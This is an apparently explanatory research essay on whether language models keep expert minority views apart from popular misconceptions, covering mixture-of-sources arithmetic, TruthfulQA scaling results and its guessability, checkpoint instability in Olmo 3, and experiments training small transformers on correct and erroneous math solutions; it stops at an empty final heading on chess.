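# Do language models represent expert minority views separately from majority opinion?

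## What it would mean to keep the two views apart

Language models learn to predict text from very large collections of it. These collections contain both popular mistakes and the work of specialists, and on some questions the mistakes are more common. A model that has learned from both could blend them into one answer, or it could keep them apart. If it keeps them apart, someone might be able to get the better-supported answer from it even where most people, or most of the text, are wrong.

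In a 2009 telephone survey of a representative sample of the US public, reported in Simons and Chabris's *What People Believe about How Memory Works* (2011), 82.7% agreed that people with amnesia typically forget their own name. All 16 of the study's experts, professors with more than ten years of experience in memory research, disagreed. Amnesia after a brain injury is most typically a loss of the ability to form new long-term memories, while forgetting who you are occurs in a much rarer fugue state. Simons and Chabris blame films for the mistake. *The two sides of the scalpel*, a history of surgery in early cinema, cites a count of at least ten silent films that used this loss of identity as a plot before 1926.

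### Four properties of a claim

A claim can be common in text, believed by most people, accepted by experts, or true. Most Americans believe the amnesia claim, but experts reject it, and it is false. Opinion surveys can't measure how often the claim appears in text, which is a separate question.

How often a claim appears in text can differ from how many people believe it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) cites a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people know that bananas are yellow and rarely mention it. Developers' choices also affect what the training text contains. Web pages make up 76.1% of the main training mix for Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published their data, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses that mix, puts science PDFs at 13.57% and English Wikipedia at 0.04%. Those shares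 depend on what the developers could collect and how they weighted it, so they are a poor guide to how many people hold a given view.

Expert opinion can also be wrong. Simons and Chabris acknowledge that researchers in the 1970s thought people recorded and recalled emotionally charged "flashbulb" memories accurately. The field has since learned that even vivid memories can be distorted, so a model that followed the experts of 1975 would have been wrong about this.

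A popular claim is either the answer most people give or the one most of the relevant text asserts, and the difference matters. An expert minority view is an answer that few people hold overall but most people with relevant expertise do; it can still be false. A well-supported claim is one that the available evidence favours, whoever holds it. Experimenters often merge these three kinds of claim for convenience. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most domain experts agree on. This definition is workable, but under it a model can't score well for being right where most experts are wrong.

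Experts who are a minority within the public also pose a different problem from dissenters who are a minority among experts. Simons and Chabris asked whether people generally notice something unexpected entering their field of view while they attend to something else. Among the public, 77.5% agreed, and so did 3 of the 16 experts, perhaps because there is little direct evidence on how often people notice unexpected events. Finding the right group of people is enough to get the expert answer about amnesia, but on unexpected events one also has to choose between members of that group. In some areas the whole field is divided. Memory researchers disagree about repression, and even about what survey respondents take the word to mean, and *Tilting at Windmills* is one side's contribution to that dispute.

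It is also not always obvious who the experts are. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* compared the public with several kinds of mental health professional. Among the public, 45.2% agreed that the mind accurately records events like a computer, compared with 15.2% of professionals who did not specialise in trauma. But 38.7% of therapists who used EMDR, an eye-movement treatment for trauma, agreed that people can accurately retrieve memories from as early as the first year of life, compared with 28.6% of the public. That gap is uncertain because there were only 62 of these therapists, but "people who work with memory" is still clearly too loose a definition of expertise.

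### What training rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 70% of the documents that raise the amnesia question continue with the popular answer and 30% with the expert one. If the model gives the popular answer probability $p$, its average loss on the question is

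$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. Truth does not enter into it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer with high likelihood on the training text.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers prove correct. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces something similar. If scaling a whole group of the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, further training could easily make that improvement, so a well-trained model should not have such a mismatch with its training text. They reproduce results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice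 questions after pretraining, and note that later training can undo this.

However, a model can match its training text and still be wrong about the world. Kalai and colleagues prove their main results for error-free text, and point out that real corpora contain many factual errors, which models may repeat. Wagner and Abend give the example of a survey in which about 10% of American adults said the Earth is flat. A model with access to the scientific evidence would be wrong to put a 10% probability on a flat Earth, even though that would match the survey.

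Besides output probabilities, researchers can measure a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input, usually by forming a weighted sum of them. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information in an accessible form. Finding out whether the model uses that information takes a further test, such as altering the activations and observing what happens to the output. Researchers have built probes for truth, though what those probes detect is disputed, and an author's identity is easier to probe for.

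### A mixture of two sources

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an incoherent encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 single-author articles, split roughly equally among the three types, and trained a small network on them without authorship labels. A probe on the network's state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Tracking authorship helps the network predict text because an article that opens with A-type beliefs is likely to continue with them.

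The same idea works as a formula. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$,

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid q)\,P(a \mid s)$$

where $P(s \mid q)$ is the weight of source $s$ given the question and its surrounding context, and $P(a \mid s)$ is the chance that text from that source gives answer $a$. To take some invented numbers, let lay text have weight 0.9 and give the expert answer 20% of the time, and let expert text have weight 0.1 and give it 95% of the time. The model then gives the expert answer with probability 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.275. Now let a prompt, perhaps one in the style of a neurology textbook, raise the weight of expert text to 0.8. The probability becomes 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.80. The model has learned nothing between the two prompts. (The expert answer overtakes the popular one once expert text has a weight above 0.4.)

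A prompt can shift a model toward expert text without naming a source. Suppose a passage has a single author who has already answered a similar question, and the same percentages apply. One expert answer in the passage raises the weight of expert text from 0.1 to 0.095/0.275, or about 0.35, and a second raises it to about 0.71. Real models show shifts of this general kind. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B, two false sentences before a statement made the correct ending 4.55 times less probable than two true sentences did. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, cites a more general result: if a model is a mixture of distributions, one per author or group, then under some technical conditions a long enough prompt can make it behave like any one of them.

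A model like this contains both views, but nothing in it marks either as correct. Swapping the labels "lay" and "expert" would not change the arithmetic. Andreas concludes that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we have no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition, only the beliefs of whichever author the context suggests.

Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it as eliciting and refining one persona, the Assistant, from the many kinds of author and character that the model learned to simulate. In the formula, post-training changes the source weights. Developers reinforce answers they consider accurate, so the model's tendency to give expert answers comes partly from outside the original text.

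### Four possibilities

When a model answers the amnesia question, at least four different things could lie behind the answer.

The simplest possibility is that the model stores only a blend. It has learned that the question goes with the popular answer 72.5% of the time and with the expert answer 27.5% of the time, and nothing more. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives a baseline for this. If every problem in the training text appears once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one, a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 0.500, so a higher score is evidence that the model has learned more than frequencies. Frequency does seem to matter in deployed models. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found a significant correlation between a statement's elicited frequency and the odds that a model classes it as not false. This is weak evidence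 for a pure blend, though, since true statements are probably more frequent anyway.

A model might instead store views by source, as Andreas's network did. Joshi and colleagues found more direct evidence of this in a small transformer, the type of network used in current language models. They trained it on arithmetic in which each operator had a true and a false meaning, and some sources used the true one far more often than others. Just before the model answered, probes read the true answer from its activations with 92% to 100% accuracy, depending on the source, and the false answer with 79% to 96%. Accuracy on unrelated control answers stayed below 48%. The network had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that matched the source. But every equation had an explicit source label, which ordinary text often lacks, and the experimenters made both answers equally easy to compute.

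A model could also learn how reliable each source is. This estimate of how often a writer is right would be separate from the weight $P(s \mid q)$, which concerns who is likely to have written a passage. The model could form the estimate on some questions and apply it to others. A model that did this would internally favour the expert view as more likely to be correct. But the estimate would still be a judgement about the writer, and it would fail wherever a generally reliable group is mistaken, as with flashbulb memories.

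Finally, a model might assess claims on evidence. It could combine case reports of patients who introduce themselves by name with descriptions of what a typical brain injury damages. It could then reach the right answer about amnesia even if every passage that addressed the question directly got it wrong. This is the most demanding possibility, and the only one that offers a principled way to get a well-supported claim from a model when the experts in its training text reject that claim.

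The same model might weigh evidence in arithmetic but repeat a blend of views about amnesia, and its behaviour can also change during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3 a few examples that were obviously true or false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested it on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Saved copies from different points in pretraining swung between tracking what is true and tracking what merely sounds true, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A finding about one copy may therefore not hold for the next.

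### Why a correct answer does not settle it

Suppose a model replies that people with amnesia usually know their own name, and assigns that answer a probability of 0.80. A blend would produce that probability if 80% of the text on the question were right, for example because articles debunking the myth outnumber those repeating it. The two-source mixture produces the same probability when the prompt sounds like a textbook. Learned reliability or an assessment of the evidence could also produce it, and the user would see the same reply in each case.

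A wrong answer is hardly more informative. Software that always picks the most probable answer will never print one with a probability of 0.275 when the alternative has a probability of 0.725, so a model that contains the expert view can look the same as one that lacks it. Wagner and Abend add that a question invites a single best response, so the probabilities a model assigns to its replies need not match the share of text, or of people, behind each answer. Lin and colleagues conceded in 2021 that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer it does not give.

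*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the difficulty of inferring a model's state from one answer, in a setting where the ideal response is known exactly. The team gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a biased coin, either as a written-out record of tosses or as a summary of the counts. An ideal observer would treat the two forms the same. The team then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. Depending on the model, 64 old tosses carried the same weight as 20 to 53 new ones when given as a record, and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. Larger models were no closer to the ideal value of 64 than smaller ones. In five of the six models that the team ran locally, estimates that were the same after a record and after a summary diverged when the same sixteen new tosses were added. Because the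 evidence was in the prompt, the experiment does not directly show how models store what they learned in training, but the same difficulty applies there.

What can separate the four possibilities is how the answer moves when something else changes.

| What the model stores | What should move its answer |
|---|---|
| Only a blend | The number of times each answer appears in training text |
| Views by source | Signs of who is writing, such as a name or a style |
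| Views by source, with learned reliability | Information that a source is usually right or wrong on other questions |
| Claims assessed on evidence | New evidence about the claim itself, even if every source disagrees |

It is easy to spoil such a test with a prompt that hints at who is right. For example, a prompt that asks for the answer a memory researcher would give implies that memory researchers are the people to ask. If the expert answer then rises from 0.275 to 0.80, the user has supplied the information that the mixture lacked. A stricter test has to withhold any such hint.

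## Questions that many people answer wrongly

Questions about popular misconceptions can test this, as long as nothing in the wording hints that the popular answer is wrong. The best-known collection is TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues released in 2021. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. One of the questions is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

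Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3, and discarded any that it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. The true answers come from Wikipedia or another listed source. A claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false.

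TruthfulQA did not measure how many people gave each false answer, or how much text contained it. One person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question answered 94% of a sample of 250 questions truthfully, so most of the true answers are easy to look up. TruthfulQA therefore tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, but it is a much weaker test of whether they represent views that only specialists hold.

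The best model, GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions when given a prompt about a Professor Smith, who avoids common myths and declines to comment unless completely certain. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so "I have no comment" passed. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers with this prompt were both true and informative, compared with 87% for the human participant. With the default prompt, a handful of ordinary trivia questions, 20% were true and 18% were both. The Professor Smith prompt therefore mostly made the model decline more often. With no prompt at all, 23% of its answers were both true and informative, slightly more than with the Professor Smith prompt.

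The result that attracted the most attention was that larger models did worse:

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The last column hardly changes after the first row. Larger models gave more false answers and fewer empty ones, such as the smallest model's reply to the mirror question, "You smash a mirror," but they did not give fewer answers that were both true and informative. Evasion by the smaller models can't be the whole explanation, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers.

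### Errors that come from imitation

Lin and colleagues attributed the trend to imitative falsehoods, the false answers that training text makes likely. They contrasted these with ordinary failures to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1,241 times 123 (the correct product is 152,643). Nothing in training rewards that mistake, so a model that fits its training text better should make it less often. But if many people in the text say that broken mirrors bring bad luck, a better fit should make that answer more likely.

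To test this explanation, they changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception, for example by asking what mops can be used for instead of broomsticks. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the changed questions, so the form of the original questions probably didn't cause their errors. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The GPT-Neo/J models, which came from a different developer and weren't used to select the questions, also did worse as they got larger.

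However, selecting questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong was bound to lower that model's score. On the 380 questions not selected this way, the average truth score fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.258 for the second largest, then rose to 0.284 for the largest. Scores still declined overall, but less steadily than in the headline result. Lin and colleagues did not count how often each falsehood appears in the training text, so the claim that the models imitate falsehoods in that text is an inference, though I think it is a reasonable one.

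### What happened to the trend

In an appendix on newer models, Lin and colleagues reported that truthfulness on the multiple-choice task stopped declining and rose slowly at the largest sizes. Anthropic had trained one of these models to behave as if its prompt always asked for helpful and honest answers. Without that training, larger versions of the model were still less truthful than smaller ones.

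*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that by January 2025 the trend had disappeared even in base models, which have had no post-training. The most capable models now often scored highest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training helps, perhaps by favouring a more truthful persona. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes a similar reversal in base models, with reasoning and truthfulness trading off below a critical model size and improving together above it.

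None of this shows why base models recovered. Larger models may have become better at distinguishing reliable text from unreliable text. But newer training sets may also contain more articles debunking the same myths, which would improve even a model that stored only a blend of expert and majority views.

### Guessable answers and familiar myths

A high score is also hard to interpret because the answer choices can reveal which one is correct. In the original multiple-choice version, each question had one true answer and four or five false ones, and some of the false ones were paraphrases of each other. Two options that mean the same thing can't both be the only correct answer, so a test-taker can rule them out. TurnTrout calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that a test-taker using simple rules could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question.

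Evans, Chua and Lin responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer, similar in format and length where possible. They also argued that models had not been exploiting the old format much, because scores on the two versions correlated closely and nearly all models did better with two choices. The second reason is weak because having only two choices raises the score from guessing to 50%, so a model that guessed when unsure would improve anyway.

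The new version was also guessable. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the true answer from the choices alone. It scored 83% on pairs it had not been trained on. They recommend having models write their own answers and using a second model to check whether these match a reference answer.

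Some of that 83% may reflect knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out that a model may infer the question from the choices. When a choice states a misconception, the model may not need to. A model that has learned that cracking your knuckles is harmless can reject the claim that it causes arthritis without knowing the question.

A classifier with no knowledge of the world measures the problem more cleanly. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built one from six surface features, such as an answer's length and its number of negations and hedging words. It told true answers from false ones in the new version with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of its accuracy came from negation. The word "nothing", for example, appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. This pattern is partly unavoidable,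 since the right response to a myth is often to deny it.

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the most revealing pairs, which cut the classifier's accuracy to 52.2% and left 476 of the 790 pairs. The ranking of 14 open-weight models was similar on the smaller set (rank correlation 0.915), so surface cues probably don't explain most of the differences between them. But only 6 of the 22 questions about superstitions remained. The cues can also mislead truth probes. One probe trained on the full set scored 26.7% on new pairs in which the false answers contained the negations.

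Recent scores are therefore hard to interpret. In May 2026, the top score on one public leaderboard was 66.9%, slightly below the six-feature classifier. Namjoo and colleagues caution that the two scores measure different things because the leaderboard models, unlike the classifier, see the question. The top model also had only 8 billion parameters, so the strongest models are probably missing from the leaderboard.

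TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and its questions may have entered training data. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this exposure from ability, and their smaller set has the same weakness. Developers may also train models to avoid these particular myths. Evans, Chua and Lin consider the benchmark a legitimate target for post-training. But such training is a serious problem for studying what a model learned from conflicting text, because researchers can learn little from a model taught to reject a myth about what it would have done with the text alone.

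Less familiar misconceptions would make a better test. *MRI-Eval* (2026) includes ten questions on misconceptions about magnetic resonance imaging. Of five models, Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly, and the other four answered eight or nine correctly and all missed one question in common. That shared mistake could come from an error common in their training text, but ten questions are far too few to show that.

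### Sounding true and being true

Wen and colleagues avoided the effects of post-training by testing checkpoints, copies of a model that its developers save during training. They used Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. Apertus is another model whose developers published their training data. All the checkpoints came from general pretraining on randomly shuffled text.

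Each prompt gave the model labeled examples that were obviously true or false, then one new statement to label. One test set contained 287 surprising truths, such as the fact that silver conducts electricity better than copper. The other contained 277 common misconceptions, such as the belief that frogs are reptiles. The labels in the examples could reflect either whether a statement is true or whether it sounds true. These two rules give different labels only on the test statements.

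Accuracy on these statements jumped up and down between checkpoints in both model families. Wen and colleagues found similar jumps in several other tests, and the most dramatic they describe is in arithmetic. The example questions had the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a model could answer the next question either by continuing the sequence or by doing the subtraction. The larger Olmo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

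They worked through several dull explanations for the jumps:

- General instability: accuracy stayed stable on ten common datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematics and general knowledge.
- A misleading score: accuracy can jump when a probability barely crosses 50%, but the gap between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers jumped too.
- The last few training examples: one further training step left the probabilities almost unchanged, even when the step was large.
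- Unfinished training: the models had seen 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule for efficient training recommends.

Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps in the arithmetic test but did not remove them. In a separate sentiment test, accuracy on reworded versions of the same dataset rose and fell together, which random noise would not produce. I find these controls fairly convincing evidence that the jumps are real.

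A checkpoint that does well on one kind of question may do badly on another, so the jumps are not a single switch between a truthful state and a gullible one. Even two sentiment datasets had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and sentiment and topic datasets had almost none.

Larger models followed the intended rule more often than smaller ones, and their results on different datasets were more closely related. Small models sometimes stayed with the shallow pattern throughout training. But large models showed the same jumps on harder tasks, and they had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared them with small models at equal training computation.

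Wen and colleagues suggest that the cause is limited capacity. In their account, a model learns shallow patterns early, and the circuits behind them (groups of connected components inside the network) later compete for space with circuits that generalise better, with the outcome depending on the text in each stretch of training. The May 2026 version of their paper described the two modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". The September abstract omits that phrase, although the paper still describes competing circuits.

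There is some evidence for the part about text. Wen and colleagues took one Olmo 3 checkpoint and continued its training on data they selected to encourage either the shallow pattern or real subtraction. In each case the model settled into the intended behaviour, while randomly chosen data produced more jumps. The experiment covered only the arithmetic test. It did not vary the model's capacity or identify any circuits, so the capacity explanation is still a conjecture.

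### Whether both answers are present at once

Accuracy can collapse and recover so quickly that the model may have both answers available throughout, competing for the output. The arithmetic result makes this plausible, because the larger Olmo 3 is unlikely to have lost the ability to subtract and then regained it within 40 billion tokens, especially while its scores on ordinary mathematics stayed stable. Similarly, a checkpoint that rejects the claim about silver may still contain the information that the claim is true.

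But results on the truth test may have a simpler explanation that needs no separate representation of truth. Suppose a model scores each statement only by how plausible it sounds, and answers "true" above some cutoff. In a made-up example, surprising truths score 0.4 and misconceptions score 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model gets both sets wrong. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 makes it get every surprising truth right, while raising it to 0.7 makes it get every misconception right instead. Moving the cutoff can therefore raise accuracy on either set from 0% to 100% without the model learning anything about which statements are true.

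This can happen because the correct label is "true" for every item in the first set and "false" for every item in the second. A checkpoint that improved on both sets at once would be harder to explain with a single cutoff. Even that would not be decisive, because the prompts had 8 labelled examples before each surprising truth and 100 before each misconception, and the cutoff could shift between them. The model might also be copying labels. In the sample prompts for both sets, the first two examples carry the label that is wrong for the test statement, so a model that repeated a recent label would seem to be judging by plausibility.

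Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a claim that surprises most people can still be common in text. For example, most people are surprised that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, but it is popular trivia, and text that mentions it may usually get it right. A model could label the claim correctly from text likelihood, without weighing any astronomical evidence.

If one checkpoint gives the true answer and the next gives the plausible one, the two answers may not coexist, because each checkpoint is a different set of weights. To show that they do, researchers would have to find the true answer inside a checkpoint that outputs the plausible one.

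Researchers could get some evidence by adding a few surprising truths to the labelled examples in the prompt. This would rule out plausibility as the intended rule without revealing the answers to new questions. If a checkpoint that had failed before now succeeded on both test sets, it must already have had the information. To find out whether the two answers compete, researchers would also need to read each answer from the activations, alter one, and see whether the output changed.

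Wen and colleagues measured how complex activations were, not which answers they contained. These measures, and similar ones based on training gradients, were poor predictors of good generalisation. Their average correlations with it ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, while picking the best layer of a random baseline gave 0.4. Checkpoints that generalised well could have either simple or complex activations.

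## Training models on correct and incorrect answers in known proportions

Researchers usually don't know how often each answer to a question appeared in a finished model's training text, so a correct reply may only mean that most of the text was correct. They can remove this uncertainty by writing the training text themselves. In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, some with correct solutions and some with incorrect ones. Krestnikov later revised the paper heavily, changing the main measure, withdrawing three of the original claims, and retitling it *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

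The problems involve arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. One is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. A computer algebra program verified the solutions. In the main setup, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

Some models were trained on scattered errors, where each wrong solution contains a plausible slip at a random step and might end in 2x + 11. Others were trained on coherent errors, where one false rule applies to every problem of a type. The rule might be to multiply only the first term in a bracket, which gives 2x + 5 here. Popular misconceptions are more like coherent errors, because people who are wrong about amnesia mostly hold the same wrong belief.

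### Counting all the wrong answers

Testing whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one is misleading when there are many possible wrong solutions. Suppose half the solutions in the training text are correct and the other half each contain one of five equally common errors. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 10%. It therefore scores 100% when the correct solution is compared with any single wrong one, even though it gives the wrong solutions the same total probability as the correct one.

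With a coherent false rule, the other 50% all goes to one wrong answer, and the same test gives a tie. A researcher who relied on paired comparisons would conclude that the model resists scattered errors but not coherent ones, even though it copied the frequencies in the training data in both cases.

Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, and added up their probabilities:

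$$\text{summed share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_j P(\text{wrong}_j)}$$

In the example above, this share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5, as expected for a model with no preference. A share above 0.5 means the model favours correct solutions more than their frequency alone would explain.

The measure works only if someone can list all the wrong answers. Krestnikov tried the measure on Wikipedia paragraphs in which the generator could replace one name with any of about 2,800 others. Even a model trained on unaltered text gave the correct name only 5.6% of the probability summed across all the candidate names, so the measure was useless there.

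### Scattered and coherent errors

In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a summed share of 59.0% against scattered errors. The share would have been 77.6% if only one wrong solution were counted, and the correct solution was ahead in 87.4% of pairs. The models did prefer the correct solution, but much less strongly than the pairwise figure alone would indicate. They showed no preference for it over coherent errors, where its share was between 46.7% and 49.3% across model sizes when both solutions had the same length.

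Krestnikov repeated the experiment with a second set of training text, in which each problem appears with only one solution, either correct or incorrect. The table gives the summed share of the correct solution.

| Parameters | Scattered errors, both solutions shown | Scattered errors, one solution shown | Coherent errors, one solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
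| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

Small models can have low shares in the first column without preferring falsehoods, because a model that can't do the mathematics spreads its probability over wrong answers even if it has never seen one. In a related test with no false solutions in the training text, the smallest model still gave the correct answer only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. This bias could hide a slight preference for the truth in small models, so only the 86-million-parameter result holds in both sets of text. A model with 418 million parameters and a newer design gave similar results, 56.3% against scattered errors and 49.7% against coherent ones.

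The difference also appears in the answers the models write. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve problems by always choosing the most probable next character, those trained on scattered errors got 52.8% right and those trained on coherent errors got 35.5%. This is weaker evidence of a preference, because the correct answer can be the most probable one merely because the wrong answers split the rest of the probability among them.

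### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

A popular misconception is a coherent error that may also be more common than the truth. The smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when coherent errors made up 60% of the training text, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%. Pairs are a fair test here because each problem has only one wrong solution.

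A model that exactly reproduced the training frequencies would give the false solution a probability of 60% on every problem in the first case, so it would prefer that solution in every pair. The actual figure of 72% is probably lower because such a small model learns imprecisely, and it is not good evidence that the model resisted the false solution. In this experiment, being correct did not help a minority solution against a consistent majority.

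Frequency also matters in models trained on ordinary text. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 1,197 facts in OLMo-7B, an older relative of Olmo 3. For each fact, they counted the documents in the model's training text that mentioned both halves, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance that the model recalled the fact. This shows that models are worse at recalling rarely mentioned facts. But Liu and colleagues did not count documents that gave a wrong answer, so their result does not show whether a common false answer keeps a model from recalling the true one.

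Scattered errors are much less harmful when they are in the majority. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on text with one, two or four wrong solutions for each correct one:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share if the model only copied frequencies | Measured share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The first figure is below 59.0% because this test included some problems whose solutions are easy to confuse with those of other problems. The gap between the last two columns grows, but less so when the solutions have equal length, and each row is based on only two training runs. Krestnikov claims only that the preference does not shrink.

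In the last row, the wrong solutions together have 63.9% of the probability. Each problem had about eight possible wrong solutions on average, so each wrong solution has roughly 8%. The correct solution makes up a fifth of the text on each problem, but it is easily the most probable single answer.

### Which errors a model can predict

Krestnikov originally attributed the preference to compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space. Correct mathematics follows from a few short rules, while each random error needs its own description, so a model that compresses its training text should learn the correct rules. A coherent false system has an equally short description, so the model should learn it just as readily.

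If so, the preference should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. The correct solution did win more pairs, 46.6% when each type of problem had one false rule and 88.3% when it had ten, but the summed share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. With ten rules, the model could not predict which one a problem would follow, so it divided its probability among them and the correct answer won more pairs.

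Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, because that result came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. A third withdrawn claim was that the preference for truth exists at every model size.

A newer experiment suggests that the predictability of the false answers matters instead. Each false answer was the true product of two numbers plus an offset. In one version, the generator chose the false answer at random. In the others, it picked the offset from a fixed table of ten, based on either the last digit of one number in the problem or the sum of two or three last digits. A model can learn the one-digit pattern fairly easily, but the patterns based on sums are harder.

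The correct answer lost its advantage when the model could partly predict the error. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% with random choice, about 49% with two or three digits, and 43.4% with one digit. The gap between random choice and one digit persisted up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the shares were 56.6% and 43.7%.

The correct answer still held 64.2% against the wrong answer that the pattern selected, so the 43.4% does not mean that the model had adopted the false system. A rough calculation from these averages gives about 43% to the correct answer, 24% to the selected wrong answer and 32% to the other wrong answers. The model had apparently learned only part of the pattern. The drop below 50% could come from a shift towards the false system or from less confidence in the true answer, and Krestnikov's saved results can't show which. The versions also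 used different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the mathematics.

It would be too strong to say that models never resist a coherent false rule, because one experiment is an exception. It also used a single false rule, but one built in a different way, and the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and above 50% at every model size. Krestnikov does not know which property of that rule made the difference.

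A model might also favor correct answers over those from a false rule if its training text contains ways to check the rule. When Krestnikov added steps that tied answers to other areas of mathematics, the smallest model's score on pairs rose from 47.2% to 70.9%, even though the errors were coherent. This would matter for popular misconceptions, many of which conflict with other things people write. But Krestnikov did not measure the summed share here, so splitting could explain some or all of the increase.

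### One model, two rules

Krestnikov measured outputs, not activations, but the coherent results include problems that were not in the training text. On these, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters still divided their probability about evenly between the correct answer and the one given by the false rule. They could not have memorised either answer, so they had probably learned both rules. This fits the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, who used probes to read both answers from a model's activations.

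*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a similar toy experiment that did examine activations. Each training example contained two statements, which were either both correct or both filled in at random. Distinguishing the two kinds of example helped the network predict the second statement, and probes could tell them apart. However, "true" in this experiment means the answer that appeared most often with a given subject, and the false answers always varied at random. If one false answer had appeared more often than the correct one, the network would presumably have represented it as true.

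All of these models are tiny by current standards, and mathematics is unusual in having short rules that determine which answer is right. In the closest test on natural text, another Wikipedia experiment, Krestnikov replaced names in half of the training paragraphs according to one fixed list. The models preferred the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not filter out a consistent substitution there either.

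### Majority votes in chess

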